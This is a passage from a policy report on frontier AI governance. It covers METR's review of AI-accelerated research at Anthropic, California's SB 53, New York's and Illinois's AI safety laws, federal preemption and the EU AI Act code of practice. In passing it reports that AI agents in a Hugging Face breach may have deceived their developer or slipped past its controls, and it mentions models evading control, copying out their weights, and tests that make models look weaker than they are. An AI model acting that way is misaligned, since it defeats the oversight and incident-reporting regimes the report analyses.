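The threshold falls well inside the interval, so the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below it. Over a year, 1.5 corresponds to a 27-fold gain and 2.8 to a gain of several hundred-fold.

The access clearly affected the result. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three such models, which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's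 team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that the reviewers simply found what they expected.

METR gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. People answered the polls quickly, and a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

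If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed. AI is therefore making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than the doubling that the policy's first comparison calls for. METR warns that the baseline, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace less exceptional. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and more automation could push them higher still.

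METR found no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that, given the findings and the wording of the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her view is debatable based on the measured speed alone, but easier to defend if expected progress also counts.

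### What Anthropic's announcement triggers

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended its registration for a share sale that could raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and existing shareholders, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. In the filing, Anthropic declared that the automated research threshold was met based on its expectations, without concluding that any existing model had passed it.

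Some coverage said Anthropic might reach this threshold soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, notes that the company was still assessing its data. The confusion comes from the policy's wording. Anthropic has crossed the threshold because it expects future models to speed up progress, but most of the threshold's duties apply only if a particular model has crossed it.

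| Consequence under the policy | What sets it off | Position after 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a risk report | The report covers a model past the threshold, and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge it | Not yet required; could apply to the next report, due by mid-February 2027 |
| Public analysis of an internal model | Anthropic finds that the model poses significantly greater research or sabotage risks than any it has publicly analysed | Depends on a separate finding, with 30 days to publish |
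| Delay to development and release | Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently develop one, and a condition about its competitors also holds | Possible already, but only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors |
| Better security, logging and alignment tests | These are the company's plans for this level of capability | Under way as public goals, with no duty to stop if Anthropic misses them |

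The rules on delay count a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the rule on outside review counts only a model covered by a risk report. So Anthropic could in principle have to delay work on a model before it had to let outsiders review its reasoning. In practice, the announcement doesn't automatically trigger either duty.

All these duties also begin with Anthropic reaching a conclusion about itself. This is a concern because, in the same filing, the company admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again. It also said that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. That change would address a more specific danger than the current threshold does.

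### Who picks, pays and publishes

When the policy requires an outside review, Anthropic chooses the reviewer in consultation with its board and must get the Trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on it and similar companies. The reviewer gets every section of the report, with redactions only where the law requires them or where they protect Anthropic's legal rights, though Anthropic can split the sections among several organisations. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly.

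METR accepts no payment for its reviews. Donors fund it, and METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it relies on for tests, research and engineering. But it depends more on access, because it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and a developer that dislikes one review can refuse the next. There is little sign so far that this has softened METR's conclusions. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in May, and by August Anthropic had given it more access than ever. But Anthropic may be unusually tolerant, and a reviewer would struggle to predict which criticism would lead a developer to refuse further access.

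Anthropic's control over publication has become more important over time. It made no cuts to METR's reviews in October 2025 or May 2026, but for the November assessment it could remove any non-public information. METR submitted a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did.

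Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the company's reasons for the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though he was still weighing it, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

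The safety argument for the redactions is strong. If Anthropic has found a way to double the pace of AI research, a public explanation could help every other developer do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage shortly before it sells shares, and readers cannot tell how much text was cut for each reason. In 2025 METR could describe the redactions as small and justified. The evidence that matters most for judging runaway AI research is also the most useful to competitors, so this problem is likely to get worse as the risk grows.

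Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data and that METR interpreted it well. Trusting METR's interpretation is a lot to ask, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

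A second organisation could examine the same confidential evidence and say whether it agreed, which would test METR's judgment without publishing information that could help Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would give more people access to confidential information, and attackers target reviewers too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

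### Reviewing several companies at once

Anthropic's record is weak evidence of how it compares with its rivals, because a company that invites outside review and has to accept the results can look worse than one that allows no review.

METR tried a broader approach in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026. It assessed whether AI agents working inside each company might deliberately cause harm there during the period from 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models and gave it non-public evidence. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve the non-public evidence that METR wanted to use publicly.

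Redactions mattered much less in the pilot. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, so readers could follow more of the reasoning than they could in November. But the pilot covered a month at four companies and could not go as deep as the autumn review, when METR spent eleven weeks on one subject at one company.

Some proposals would sort AI audits into grades, from a brief check of documents the company supplies to continuous verification that could expose deliberate deception. This would help people tell a thorough review from a superficial one, much as RAND's levels do for security. Anthropic already sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers by access and freedom to publish, but Anthropic itself decides which tier each evaluator belongs in.

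METR's reviews suggest that a useful standard would grade the reviewer's access separately from openness, meaning how much of the evidence the public can check. The November assessment would score highly for access and poorly for openness. The 2025 pilot would score highly for openness, since Anthropic cut little of importance, but poorly for access, since METR interviewed only one employee and had to accept some of the company's figures as given. The standard would also have to specify which risks the reviewer examined, or people could again mistake an audit of research speed for an audit of biological safeguards. These details will matter more where the law requires audits, as it does in Illinois.

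## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's follows on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law starts to apply the same day and adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. All three states let companies write most of the commitments they must follow, so a company can reduce its obligations by committing to less. Congress may override parts of these laws before it is clear how well they work.

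### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The calculations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the limit by training in stages.

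The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
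6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

California law lets each company set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards. The company must then follow what it has written and meet several deadlines.

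| When | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| On releasing a new or substantially modified model | Publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to the same office |
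| Within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Within 30 days of a material change to its framework | Publish the new text and a justification |
| At least once a year | Review the framework |

The internal-use summaries cover only the assessments a company chose to make, so a company with weak tests can honestly send a reassuring summary. California also exempts these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will give legislators a yearly report on incidents that does not name the companies.

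The term "critical safety incident" covers only four kinds of event: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing model weights, death or injury from a model that escapes control, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries, so the deception category seems the most likely to apply. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. It would be harder to determine whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company or had only slipped past its controls.

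Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53, and will often need someone inside the company to explain what went wrong. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learned of a violation would have to rely on California's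 general whistleblower law.

An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state therefore has no way to verify compliance. It adds that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The group is right about the statute alone, but a company must provide any safeguard it has promised in its framework.

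### Proving a breach

The wording of a promise determines how hard it is to enforce. Gallagher describes two promises worth comparing in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Google promised to evaluate a model again after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses both companies of falling short. The comparison below treats both promises as if SB 53 covered them, although xAI's release came before the law took effect.

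| | xAI's limit on lying | Google's rule on new evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A week after setting the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| The company's defence | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding | Evaluations of the older model still applied, and Google had run additional ones |
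| What the attorney general could show from public evidence | The limit, the score and the release | The promise and the jump in performance |
| What would remain in dispute | Whether the limit had an exception for coding models | Whether the jump was "material", and whether the additional evaluations were enough |

In both cases the attorney general would also have to prove that the framework covered the model. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, and a small coding model might fall below it. But the attorney general would not have to prove bad faith. The statute excuses false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover breaking the framework itself.

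The case against xAI would be fairly simple, because a court could compare two numbers, while the case against Google would need internal records, expert witnesses and an argument about the word "material". Any lawyer who compared the two would advise a client to make less precise commitments, like Google's, even if the client intended to behave well, because a company can break a precise promise by honest mistake.

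Some parts of SB 53 discourage loose frameworks. A company's framework must cover all ten subjects listed in the law, including the difficult ones. The company must also summarise its test results whenever it releases a model, so outsiders can compare them with the company's promises. If it weakens the framework, it must publicly justify the change within 30 days of making it. It also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, which makes it hard to publish a loose framework and advertise it as strict.

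None of these rules sets a minimum level of precision. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. That is roughly what one would expect from a law that requires companies to cover certain subjects but lets them decide the content. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball defends this approach because AI is changing so fast. She agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules, but would have an independent body write them instead of the companies, as in American accounting.

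The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at less than a millionth of the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in 2026. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat releasing a model without a promised safeguard as one violation or as many. For companies as large as OpenAI, a public finding that they broke the law would probably matter more than the fine.

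### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made an early attempt to use SB 53 in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes the release as the company's first to be treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without the protection against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework requires for models treated as High.

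OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

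OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a misaligned model can do less damage if it cannot work alone for long. But Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the original wording was unambiguous, and Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

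A promise does little to constrain a company that can wait to explain what it means until the day it relies on the explanation. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the revision and a justification, and a clarification that removes a duty could be treated as a material change. A court could also reject OpenAI's reading, since nothing in the statute requires judges to defer to a company's interpretation of its own framework.

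The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Five months later, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place. California sued OpenAI over the breach in November.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

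Anthropic supported SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said the new document would serve "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, model weight security and incidents.

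Gallagher calls the framework much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes the narrower complaint that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, but a company can do that without promising a particular action, so a framework could deserve Calvin's criticism and still comply with the law.

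Dario Amodei defended having two documents as necessary for flexibility. If every ambitious statement could lead to a lawsuit, a company might stop making them, and the public would lose a useful account of what its staff think safety requires. The serious drawback is that Anthropic's rules on delaying a model or telling the board about a violation are in the voluntary policy, so the attorney general cannot enforce them as part of the company's SB 53 framework. OpenAI has since also published a separate document for its legal duties.

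SB 53 still applies indirectly to the voluntary policy because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic announced that it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when its leaders knew it had not, the attorney general could sue over the announcement. Openly deciding to abandon part of the policy would not be a false statement.

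In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. It did so openly and with a long explanation. SB 53 would have required no more than that, even if the promise had been in the compliance document. The law deters companies from breaking promises in secret but lets them withdraw promises easily.

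### New York's deadlines and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follow California's model with some additions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main addition | First of the three | Faster reporting and an office that can make rules | Yearly independent audits |
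| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), so it cannot wait until it finishes investigating. That would matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where engineers may take weeks to work out what a group of agents did. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

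Under the deal Governor Kathy Hochul made with legislators in December 2025, New York frameworks must describe a company's measures in "detail" and explain how the company will "handle" risks, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. New York's wording could help the state reject an empty framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can also make rules. If it specifies how much detail is enough, companies will find it harder to meet the law with general statements. California gave up a similar option when it took rule-making power from its attorney general, and its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators each year.

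Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the independent audit as the main way it goes further than the California and New York laws. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report and send them to the state.

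In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI would have had to show its evidence about autonomy to an outside auditor with these powers, and the auditor would have had to decide whether the safeguard was compulsory. But that decision could have come up to a year after the release. The auditor would also mainly judge whether the company "substantially complied", a standard that might excuse a single lapse in a well-run programme.

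Gallagher points out that auditing helps little if the standards are weak. She expects an auditor would find Anthropic compliant with its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Illinois also has auditors assess a company's internal controls, which could expose careless management even if the company's commitments are weak, but auditors cannot add a threshold that the company left out. New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's audits would together address more of the problem than either would alone, and companies that operate in both states will face both from 2028.

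### The limits of "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
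- evaded the control of its developer or user

Mass job loss does not fit the statute's definition. It would come from millions of separate decisions by employers, and a model that lawfully does an accountant's work has done nothing on the list. Lost wages are also hard to treat as damage to property, and the statute explicitly excludes falls in share value. A loss of human influence over courts or welfare offices fits the definition even less, because it might never cause an identifiable death or financial loss.

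SB 53 does not cover most manipulation. If a model acting on its own stole more than $1 billion through fraud in a single incident, the law would cover it as theft by false pretences. It would not cover a model that misled voters across a whole country, whatever the result of the election. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not apply if that government legally used AI to concentrate power.

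The narrow definition has practical advantages. An attorney general can investigate whether a company ran a promised test for biological weapons, but would find it very hard to prove that one model caused a rise in unemployment. It would also be odd to fine an AI company for layoffs that employers made and legislators allowed.

But SB 53's definition of a framework may weaken companies' voluntary promises. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If Google failed to follow its own procedure for a manipulative model, it could argue that this part of its document was not legally a framework. The attorney general might then have to rely on consumer protection law.

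The main federal proposals use similar limits. A House discussion draft from June 2026 had the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft dealt with employment separately, through research programmes to track AI's effect on jobs.

### The fight over federal preemption

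Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress has tried and failed to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds.

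Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument by Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. EPIC also disputes a July 2026 Federal Trade Commission proposal under which federal regulatory schemes would preempt state AI laws to the extent that they conflict, even though Congress had never said so. SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

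Federal pressure has still affected state legislation. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with different risks. The state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill much like SB 53. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died after passing a state House committee without opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

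Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow dozens of different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Based on its own assumptions, it estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The argument about differing rules is weaker for frontier developers than for businesses in general, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as largely harmonised and already a national standard in effect.

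The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the House bill closest to a national rule. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, in exchange for audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The narrower July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risk by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

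Anthropic's position has been hard to follow. In June, Anthropic (2026) argued that federal law should override state law only in specific areas, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and that companies obeying federal rules should get no immunity from state law. It wanted states to keep full authority until there was a strong federal law. In October it emerged that Anthropic had given some congressional offices a draft bill that would override certain state laws. The draft would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the risk was imminent and roughly as large as those covered by SB 53. No other federal agency could suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

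Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that a federal law should preempt states only if it was stronger overall than what states could do themselves. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" Anthropic had always set as its condition for preemption. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should remain free to go further than Congress in most areas.

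The November elections changed the prospects for preemption. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the new Congress meets in January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's ban to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does but override weaker laws. She has not yet released the full text.

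If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a federal floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive. Other comparisons would be harder. For example, Congress might require audits every six months but let companies keep the results private, while Illinois still required one audit a year with a published summary. Companies would not know which law to follow until someone decided which was more protective.

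## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The Act and the code cover more kinds of harm than the American state laws, and the fines can be far larger. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. By early December it was reportedly preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

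### From the law to a company's framework

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The market impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

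The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then.

The Act states the duties in general terms, and the code supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The first of its ten commitments is to write a framework. A company that signs the code follows it, including by writing a framework, to show that it complies with the Act. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but the Commission promises signatories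 a lighter burden and more legal certainty.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories to the code of practice, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other means.

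### What a signatory must do

If Larkfield, the invented company in the first section, signed the code, it would have to complete a full risk assessment before releasing its model in the EU:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
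3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards and start again.

This is close to what Siméon Campos wanted in 2023, when he complained that Anthropic had skipped the step of deciding how much risk to accept. But a company can still give its estimates in words such as "moderate", so readers may not learn what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

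A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. As written, this is a version of the promise to stop that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule is less strict than its wording suggests, but the company must justify those criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

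| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release | Approve its framework |
| Within five business days of approving the framework or an update | Give the AI Office the unredacted text |
| By the day of release | Give the AI Office a report on the model |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Update the model report, with some exceptions |
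| At least every 12 months after release | Check whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it |

The AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to submit the full model report, but the company must first send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

The company must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. SB 53 doesn't require this. A regulator could use the forecast to prepare for a dangerous ability before it exists, and could later check how accurate the company's forecasts were.

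The model report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would help the AI Office spot a test that had made a model look weaker than it was. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The company publishes only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

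### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Companies must have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, test a model before release. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The outside evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally. The company may skip outside testing if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. If it could not find any, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

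After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by contrast, could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. The code might not have prevented this, because it protects people who test a model, but METR also relied on confidential company records.

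The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

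The Hugging Face breach would be easier to classify under the EU rules than under SB 53, which has no general category for cyberattacks without injuries. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

### Four fixed risks and a wider list

The code covers long-term effects on society by requiring every signatory to assess four specified risks and to consider whether its model poses others from a much wider list.

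| | Specified risks | Wider list |
|---|---|---|
| What they include | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Examples of social harm | Campaigns that distort public opinion | Damage to democratic processes, economic security, privacy or public mental health; concentration of power |
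| When a full assessment is required | Always | If the company decides that its model poses the risk and that the risk is systemic |
| How the company judges acceptability | Measurable risk tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

The specified risks cover only part of the slow harm discussed earlier. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so it does not cover the case of a welfare office that can switch off its models but no longer knows how to work without them. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which may exclude a chatbot that shifts opinions across millions of conversations without anyone intending it.

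The wider list includes concentration of power, for which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no threshold in their own frameworks. But a risk on this list counts as systemic only if it meets every part of the Act's definition. Mass job loss would probably affect the EU market significantly and spread at scale, but a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because older, cheaper ones also replace workers.

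The code still leaves more room to address slow harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. Under the code, speed and irreversibility count towards classifying a risk as systemic but are not required. If a company classified job loss as a systemic risk, it would have to write scenarios, estimate the harm and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. It might also have to withhold a model.

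A company that reaches the opposite conclusion has much less to do. It must describe in its model report how it looked for risks on the wider list, so the AI Office can question a weak process. But the company makes the initial decision, and its published summary doesn't have to explain why it left out concentration of power. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, which suggests that the Commission expects companies to take at least part of the wider list seriously.

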